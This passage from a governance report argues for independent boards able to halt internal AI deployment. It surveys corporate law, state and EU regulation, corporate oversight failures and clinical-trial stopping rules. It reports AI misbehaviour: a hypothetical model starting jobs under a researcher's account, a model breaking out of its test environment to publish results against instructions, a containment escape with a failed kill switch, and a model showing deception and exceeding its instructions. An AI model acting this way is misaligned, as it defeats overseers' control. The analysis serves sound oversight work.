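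On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling without deciding whether the company had adopted the provisions properly. It reasoned that the charter could lawfully have contained them, so the agreement was at most voidable, meaning a court could cancel it only if someone objected in time. The stockholder sued about six years after the comparable three-year time limit had passed.

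The court's reasoning is useful for designing an oversight board. If a charter can give a founder a veto over most of a company's decisions, it can very probably give outsiders a veto over which AI models the staff use.

A contract without a charter provision would be riskier because Section 122(18) covers agreements with current or prospective stockholders, and members of an independent board shouldn't own shares. The company could instead sign one with a stockholder that supports the arrangement, such as the OpenAI Foundation, and name the oversight board as the body whose approval the company needs.

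Without a stockholder as a party, the contract would depend on older case law, under which a court asks how much of the directors' judgment the contract takes away. Restricting one model for 90 days takes away little, while a permanent veto over every model takes away a great deal at a company that only builds and uses AI. If a court treated such a contract as voidable, a stockholder angry about an expensive halt could try to have the contract canceled, and it would be most vulnerable in its first three years.

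Section 122(18) could also weaken an oversight board. A founder with shares might sign an agreement under which the company needs the founder's consent before suspending a research model. Such an agreement cannot override the charter, which is another reason to put the oversight board's powers there.

The members would also take on some legal risk. Under section 141(a), a charter that transfers directors' powers to other people also transfers the corresponding duties. A stockholder might then sue the members over a halt, so the company should insure them. Otherwise, the threat of a lawsuit could influence their votes as much as the threat of dismissal.

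### Directors who ignore a warning

Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central legal and safety risks, and must not consciously ignore warnings. Stockholder lawsuits over this duty rarely progressed far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. That case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people.

According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the directors had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no procedure requiring managers to tell them about problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so it was not enough for managers to talk to the directors about operations in general.

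In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar case proceed over two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Directors of a frontier AI company could reasonably conclude that they need a committee that receives regular reports on internal systems. Suppose the IDT reports that Heron has been starting jobs under a researcher's account, the oversight board recommends a halt, and the directors never discuss it. Their inaction would look much worse in court than a decision to continue after careful debate. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that executives have a similar duty within their own areas.

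These cases give directors a reason to listen to an oversight board, but they don't make its order to halt a deployment enforceable. Stockholders brought the lawsuits after people had died, and they sued on behalf of the companies, so any money recovered went to the companies and not to the victims' families. Directors who discuss a warning and then make a bad decision in good faith are generally safe from this kind of claim.

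It is also uncertain how far the duty covers dangers that involve no lawbreaking. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulations, and courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. SB 53 may therefore matter more than its penalties suggest, because directors have a clearer duty to monitor whether their company follows its safety framework once the law requires it to.

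OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which adds some protection for directors who order a halt. Directors of these companies must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A halt that costs $140 million is easier to defend under that rule. But directors who keep Heron running can usually defend their choice too. A court will accept the decision of directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

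People harmed by Heron cannot sue to enforce this balance. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Stockholders could meet this requirement much more easily once Anthropic went public, since 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. But investors who can afford $2 million in shares may be more interested in ending a halt than in starting one.

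### What the law requires of companies' own governance

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate how companies assess danger, but neither requires a body with power to halt a system. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they cover internal use in separate, nearly identical provisions.

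Under those provisions, large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Giving Heron to 400 researchers would probably count, but a trial with 40 might not, even if Heron could merge code without review.

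| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | A high-level framework; detailed reports once a model is on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Reports required throughout a model's life |
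| Who decides which changes to a model matter | The company | The company | The company, with more specific triggers |
| Finding the companies covered | No registration | Registration, renewed every two years | Notification by the company |

If a company wrote its oversight board into its safety framework and then ignored the board's order to halt, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, the halt would have cost the company $140 million. Unless the attorney general counted every day or every user as a separate violation, breaking the law would cost the company far less than obeying the board.

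If the company instead removed the board from its framework, it would have 30 days after the change to publish the new version, as Kwon and Casper note. The public might therefore learn of the change after the board had lost its powers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The evidence can inform later laws. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

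The report treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and that choice could greatly affect whether an oversight board's decisions are enforceable. If a framework says only that "senior leaders review internal risks", a chief executive who restarts Heron has broken no promise. The attorney general has a specific commitment to enforce if the framework says that Heron stays off until four of seven board members vote to restart it.

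Checking companies' claims is harder. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either state's law as of January 2026. In September, California passed a law to certify independent organizations that can examine AI systems and recommend fixes. Their work would give an oversight board useful evidence, but the board would still need its own authority to act on it.

Carnegie's contributors have close ties to the people the law affects. One is Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic, and another has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out SB 53. Their experience is relevant, but their ties are worth keeping in mind when the report recommends trusting companies first and checking later.

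### Whether European law reaches internal use

Kwon and Casper explain how the EU AI Act might cover a model like Heron, which seems to be excluded because the Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that a company should count as having placed its own model on the market if it builds the model into such a system. Connecting Heron to a job scheduler and a codebase could meet that description.

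The recital also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exception for Heron. Regulators could answer that Heron is essential because it writes training code for the company's next product. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover systems used to speed up commercial development.

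The Act's code of practice is more specific about governance. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to assign responsibility for oversight, for example to a committee of the board of directors, and to provide the people responsible with enough staff, money, information and computing power. An oversight board could cite these promises if management cut its testing budget.

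However, signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that sign also decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, and Kwon and Casper warn that these companies might treat internal use as lower-risk and apply weaker safeguards. The European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Taking Heron off the market would achieve nothing if only employees used it, so an order to reduce the risk would be more useful.

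### Proposals for government power to halt internal use

No US law yet gives a government agency a dedicated emergency power to switch off an internal AI system. The most detailed proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would let senior federal officials halt development, internal deployment or release, and order specific safeguards.

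Such an order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would remain in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The government's emergency power would be more a backup for an oversight board than a replacement. A board could suspend Heron because of a credible warning, or remove one of its permissions because a test looked odd, long before anyone could prove imminent harm. If management defied the board, board members could take their evidence to federal officials. But the government could not use its emergency power while the danger was real but not yet imminent, which is often when a system is easiest to halt.

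Another part of ARI's plan could help a board more often. Every developer would have to list the conditions for stopping development or deployment in its framework, which would have to meet federal standards. If there were a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the company should halt until it was resolved. Heron would therefore be halted while the board and the chief executive disagreed about its safeguards. ARI would also require each company to name an officer responsible for the framework, but wouldn't require an oversight board.

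On November 18, 2026, California officials recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, which an oversight board could use for its own halts.

The same recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Under a cap, an oversight board could set stricter limits on Heron's access to training code, but neither the board nor the company could approve work above the state's limit. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

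Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither this outline nor California's summary specifies what evidence would justify a shutdown. An oversight board could partly make up for this by agreeing with the company in advance on signs of danger, such as a model leaving its test environment, and reporting them to officials when they occur.

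The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bureau of AI reports that an updated version would guarantee independent verification organizations access inside companies and penalize companies for near misses. These measures would give a board better information, but they wouldn't compel management to follow its decisions.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including weak controls on internal deployment before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee that a company will act when its assessment differs from the institute's.

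The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. An oversight board would then apply the government's threshold instead of choosing its own. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could make it riskier for executives to overrule a board's warning. But as the committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could regulate work in Google DeepMind's London offices but would have far less power over a model that an American company ran only on servers in the United States.

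## How AI companies' oversight bodies have fared under commercial pressure

A board with full legal authority can still fail to enforce a decision if the people who must carry it out refuse. AI companies' oversight bodies have had few public disputes with management, and none is known to have begun with a board ordering staff to stop using an internal system. The closest cases involve bodies that removed a chief executive, reviewed models before release or advised against a product. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work in 2026, but those halts are evidence about boards only if a board ordered them.

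### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without consulting investors. Three of the six directors worked outside OpenAI and owned no shares in it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, four of OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Their public statement gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

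More of their reasons emerged in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" by Altman that included "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed writing a memo, 52 pages long according to 93.5 The Lloyd, that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year. Altman rejected the testimony and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

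Employees put the most pressure on the directors. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody had properly explained his firing, but they also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Investors, who had no vote on the board, also lobbied for Altman's return.

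Microsoft made the employees' threat credible. Within three days it announced it was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and offered jobs to colleagues who wanted to follow. Microsoft also ran the servers that OpenAI depended on and had rights to much of its technology. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI but might have lost almost all the staff needed to run it.

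Altman returned five days after the firing. Sutskever had signed the employees' letter by then, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The crisis is strong evidence that legal authority isn't enough when staff can leave together and a rich partner is ready to employ them. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board halted a model. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm's review found that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing. OpenAI never published the full review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. The directors who fired Altman had also used their most drastic power. If a board instead suspended Heron, the hypothetical research model from earlier examples,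 for two weeks, the model's 400 users would be annoyed, but few would resign.

The directors made their position worse by not explaining themselves, because employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without hearing the directors' reasons. An oversight board would often have good reason to keep details of a halt secret, so it should agree with the company in advance on what it can tell staff.

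A month after the crisis, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which already gave the board the right to reverse leaders' safety decisions, ETV Bharat reported at the time. This power was more precise than dismissing the chief executive, but it did not reduce the ability of employees and Microsoft to resist the board.

The financial pressure would be greater today. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, about ten times the 2023 figure. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that he held about $30 billion in shares, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They have more direct experience of the problem than almost anyone, but they also lost the dispute.

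### The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. Its formal approval power was close to what Apollo's proposal gives the IDOB. A dispute over an early version of GPT-4 tested the board. Microsoft wanted to try the model in its Bing search engine while preparing to challenge Google.

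Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft ran the test without approval. Microsoft first denied this, then withdrew the denial.

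OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Toner asked for the paperwork, it showed approval for only one.

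According to the same account, Altman later told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. If the account is accurate, an executive could have exempted a model from review by claiming that someone else had permitted it. An oversight board could guard against this by requiring every exemption in writing and having the IDT withhold access until it receives the board's signed decision.

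The India test went ahead, and Microsoft released the new Bing in February 2023. This is the case most relevant to internal deployment because neither company had announced the model, although members of the public used it. Microsoft was supposed to get the joint board's approval, but it already had the model and could run it without anyone's help. Heron's board would be in the same position if the head of research could create user accounts without the IDT.

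### Google's council and DeepMind's search for independence

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council could only give advice. Google announced it on March 26, 2019, with eight outside members who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The dispute was over its membership. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Other critics objected to a member who ran a drone company, and one member resigned.

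Google closed the council on April 4, before its first meeting. The pressure was political rather than commercial, so the case reveals little about how advisers behave when following their advice would cost the company money. It does show how quickly a company can abolish a body that has no contract or legal status, and that employees may reject a board whose members they had no part in choosing.

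DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to obtain a stronger oversight body. Its founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. According to a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine 1843, the agreement would have given that board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never published the names of the board's members, and there is no public record of the board making a decision.

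The founders then negotiated with Google over a new legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, that would have made DeepMind more independent. They argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful technology. But Google had strong reasons to keep a laboratory it had paid for, and DeepMind relied on Google's money. In 2019, Google's parent company waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

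The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a body made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders never got to test whether an independent board could halt a system. Their failure suggests that a laboratory has the most bargaining power before it accepts an owner's money, and that a promise about future technology is easy to leave unfulfilled in the meantime.

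DeepMind ran one independent body that worked for a while. From 2016, a panel of outside reviewers examined its health projects, questioned staff and published annual reports, some of them critical. The panel could not halt a project. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the health team, and this reorganization ended the panel without anyone having to overrule it. A reorganization could end an oversight board in the same way unless the board's charter applied to any successor team that used the same models.

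### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board had no veto, but Axon had promised to consult it. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Axon gave up fairly little by following that advice, since the technology was still too unreliable for the purpose.

The board later clashed with Axon over drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022, after about a year of discussion, its members voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for use in schools. The board received very little notice, and the plan went well beyond the trial it had just opposed.

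Smith was responding to public demand for a way to stop school shootings, but a new use for Tasers was also a commercial opportunity. The board published its objections on the day of the announcement. Three days later Smith said Axon was pausing the project, but nine board members still announced their resignations on June 6. They included Miles Brundage, now the head of AVERI. In their statement, they wrote that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner.

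The members could not stop the announcement, but the project stopped within days. Their public objections probably contributed, although schools, journalists and civil liberties groups were criticizing the plan too. Resignation is a poor way for an oversight board to exert pressure because its members can do it only once, and it leaves the company with fewer critics. It would be even less effective against internal deployment, because members who resigned over Heron might not be allowed to say what it was, whereas everyone could understand what was wrong with an armed drone in a school.

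### OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

An oversight board would also depend on staff whom management can reassign. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against those risks, but it had no power to halt a model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering. Constantin describes the dispute over what happened to the team.

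OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle separate subjects, but they disagree over whether this still amounts to a preparedness team.

Management appears to have made this decision alone. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view, though Jain's position could make up for that. The cybersecurity lead might find Heron fairly mediocre at hacking, while the self-improvement lead might find it useful for research. Someone would have to ask whether a model with both abilities could get around its monitor. A board that relied on this team for evidence should at least have the right to object before management split it up.

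Launch dates had put pressure on OpenAI's testing before. In 2024 the company compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week, The Decoder reported. An OpenAI representative quoted by the Sun Journal said the preparedness team had executives' full support. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier, already tested version. This was a sensible way to protect customers, but it would not have affected staff already using the newer version.

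David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Robinson's job was to explain the company's safety decisions, and it carried no authority to stop a launch. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it keeps improving its safety measures.

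This is one former employee's judgment, but Robinson worked there for three and a half years and saw many launches up close. Robinson blames the culture more than any missing rule, which complicates the case for a new board. A board that could delay a model would give staff some of the time Robinson thinks they lack. But in a company that regarded safety work as an obstacle, staff might look for ways around the board or stop sharing information with it.

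Bot Mutiny also notes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch, whose article Bot Mutiny summarizes, did not report any connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were justified, they might make other employees more cautious about sharing information, so a board would need a written rule that giving it evidence is never a breach of confidentiality.

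### Halts in 2026 and who ordered them

In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back several pieces of work for safety reasons. These decisions were costly, and they are the best evidence that a frontier company will sometimes accept a delay. Neither company credited a board with any of these decisions when explaining them.

| What the company halted | When (2026) | Who explained it publicly | Did it restrict internal use? |
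|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Before July 20 | The company, in an unsigned post | Yes |
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, plus its largest planned run | July and August | The company and its chief scientist | Partly |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security standards | August | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models for several weeks | Summer | The company | Not stated |
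| OpenAI: training of its latest models | September 25 | The company | Not stated |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | The head of safety systems | Not stated |

The clearest case of a company halting internal deployment involved a model that OpenAI built for long tasks. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then also posted the results on a public website. After several incidents, OpenAI paused staff access, built new safeguards and restored limited access. OpenAI's account does not identify who decided to pause or resume access, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety body forced the decision or heard about it later.

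According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the July and August pause in training was OpenAI's first for safety reasons. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A written commitment may have helped in Astra's case. Forlini points out that the Preparedness Framework's rule for "Critical" models already called for a pause. Goryachev notes that the decision still belonged to company leaders, with oversight from the directors' committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the government of the delay voluntarily. The delay was also short. OpenAI restricted Astra on August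 7 and began releasing it 27 days later, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Anthropic's experience suggests that a written commitment doesn't always determine whether a company pauses. Axios notes that the company once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its controls, then dropped the promise in February 2026. It paused some training anyway that summer, after two incidents in which its models acted without authorization. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

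OpenAI paused training again on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's incident report linked the pause to a different event. On September 20, an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment, and a kill switch failed. A board with undisputed authority to halt the model would still have needed a working switch to do so.

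*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company itself would judge whether it had met that condition. An oversight board would take that decision away from the people waiting to restart the work.

Three days later OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain said OpenAI canceled the release because the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) likewise describes the cancellation as OpenAI's own choice.

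Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI's decision came a day before its developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for accepting these consequences but objects that a private company made a "seemingly unilateral decision" about a danger to everyone. Rivals could also take advantage of the delay, so the next company to face the choice might decide differently.

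Even after canceling the release, OpenAI may still have been running a model internally that it considered too deceptive for customers, because it said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", but canceling a release does not by itself limit what staff can do with a model.

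Some commercial pressure favored these halts. Lawmakers and more than 1,100 AI company employees were calling for restraint, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident like the Hugging Face attack could have hurt them more than losing a few weeks of training. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which could be a reason either to fix the models or to say less about them. The halts therefore show that executives will stop work when they think it is worthwhile, but a board matters most for halts that executives don't think are worthwhile.

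### How much so few cases can prove

The public record probably makes oversight bodies look weaker than they are. If a committee asks for a month's delay and management agrees, outsiders may never hear about it, while a public quarrel becomes news. As a hypothetical example, suppose oversight bodies win 90 of 100 disputes with managers. If outsiders hear about 5% of the wins and 80% of the losses, they will learn of four or five wins and eight losses. They would conclude that the bodies lose almost two-thirds of the time, rather than 10%.

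In an Associated Press interview carried by UNB, Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, discussed its authority to halt releases. He declined to say whether the committee had ever used that authority, because its proceedings are confidential. There is also no public record of a dispute over a model involving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Pauses ordered by executives can also be hard for outsiders to detect. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By early September, it had disclosed its own several-week pause in training. A company that can stop training for that long before the public hears of it could also suspend a single internal model without the public noticing.

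The cases are also not independent tests, because OpenAI is involved in most of them and the problems with the joint safety board contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman. The disputes involving Axon and Google's council add some variety, but neither involved a frontier model. The cases can show how an oversight body might fail but not how often, and none directly tested a board that had reliable information, a working off switch and authority over internal use.

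### Where bodies gave way and where they held

| Body | Who could get around it | What leverage it had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Employees, by leaving together for Microsoft | Legal control of the company |
| Joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft, by running the model itself | A required approval |
| Google's external council | Google, by closing it | Its members' reputations |
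| DeepMind's proposed boards | Google, as owner and funder | The founders' position before the 2014 sale |
| Axon's ethics board | The chief executive, by announcing first | Public objections and resignations |

In every case where an oversight body gave way, someone could proceed without its cooperation. OpenAI's directors had the strongest legal position but still lost, because their authority covered the company but not the people who worked there. The joint safety board failed because Microsoft could run the model without its help, and a technical lock might have been enough to prevent the test. For Heron, control over user accounts could therefore matter more in the first few hours than any clause in the charter.

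Another common weakness is that oversight bodies learn of decisions late. Axon's board had almost no time to respond to the drone plan, and OpenAI's directors heard about the India test in a hallway. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors had also learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By the time a body hears about such a decision, management has committed itself publicly or already has results to defend. Objecting then means asking an executive to reverse a decision, which is harder than asking for a delay.

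Oversight held up best when management already agreed with it or when someone outside the company had legal power over the company. Axon accepted the advice on facial recognition, and OpenAI's executives chose the 2026 pauses. The commercial pressure was greater in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors had wanted a simpler structure, and a great deal of money depended on the result. The attorneys general could have sued the company, and OpenAI could not dismiss them or hire away their staff.

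Employees influenced these outcomes at least as much as investors did. They brought down Google's council in 2019 and OpenAI's board in 2023. But an employee also told OpenAI's directors about the India test, and many employees supported a slower pace in 2026. A board that halted Heron would be more likely to keep it off if the researchers who used it already trusted the board. The board could earn some of that trust by explaining smaller restrictions and lifting them promptly when the evidence changed.

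## Boards with power to stop work in other fields

Other fields have used boards to stop or restrict valuable work for decades, and investigators have tested some of these boards much more thoroughly than anyone has tested an AI company's board. The four kinds below differ mainly in who makes the final decision and who backs the board if someone ignores it.

| Body | What it reviews | Who has the last word | Who can step in |
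|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Results of a clinical trial while it is running | Usually the people running or paying for the trial | Ethics committees and drug regulators |
| Institutional review board | Plans for research on people | The board | Federal health agencies |
| Nuclear safety review board | Safety problems at a plant | The plant's executives | A regulator that can close the plant |
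| Meta's Oversight Board | Posts, accounts and content rules | The board on individual posts, Meta on rules | No regulator enforces its rulings |

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a small group of independent experts who examine a trial's results while the trial is still running. The doctors running the trial usually don't see these results, because early figures can mislead them and change how they treat patients. The committee can recommend continuing the trial, changing it, or stopping it.

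One trial tests whether chemotherapy before and after surgery helps people whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Its protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, has a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician review the results after 80, 160 and 240 patients complete treatment. The trial ends at the first review if fewer than 50% of the chemotherapy group complete the planned operation. It also ends if the rate of major complications is at least 20% higher in that group than in the comparison group.

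Suppose each group has 40 patients at the first review and "20%" means 20 percentage points. If 10 patients in the comparison group have major complications (25%), then 18 in the chemotherapy group (45%) would end the trial. If the true rate is 25% in both groups, the rule would stop the trial by chance about 3% of the time. If chemotherapy raises the true rate to 45%, the rule would stop the trial only slightly more than half the time, so it can easily miss serious harm.

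For this reason, committees also use their judgment. *Rationale and design of a randomized clinical trial*, the protocol for a study of brain protection during a heart procedure, lets the committee recommend stopping over any safety concern, even without a statistically significant difference.

A second trial shows how a strict rule for intervening can let harm continue. It compared a forceful way of reopening the lungs of patients on ventilators with a gentler one. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial, the committee reviewed the results after 172 and 344 deaths. It would intervene if the forceful method increased deaths by so much that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time (a p-value below 0.01). The threshold was strict because repeated checks make a false alarm more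 likely. Three checks at the usual 5% threshold would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 11%.

The trial ran to its planned end. In the results, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2017, 55.3% of patients treated with the forceful method died within 28 days, compared with 49.3% of those treated with the gentler one. At the gentler method's death rate, about 30 fewer of the 501 patients in the forceful group would have died. The final p-value was 0.04, so even the complete data would not have met the threshold for stopping early.

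Monitoring committees are formally advisory. In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee makes the final decision, but it must send the monitoring committee's advice to an ethics committee and report any part it doesn't follow. If executives had to tell an outside body whenever they overruled an oversight board, they would probably overrule it less often.

There seems to be no good estimate of how often sponsors reject a committee's advice. The closest evidence comes from *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, which examined 586 published trials that reported an interim analysis. About 76% continued as planned, 9% stopped early because the treatment worked, 4% stopped because of harm, and 5% stopped because they were unlikely to show anything useful. These figures don't show how many trials continued against a committee's advice.

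Sponsors may also be able to see results during a trial when they should not. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* compared the documents of 42 trials and found that the sponsor could see results during the trial in eight and could not in 14. The documents for the other 20 were unclear.

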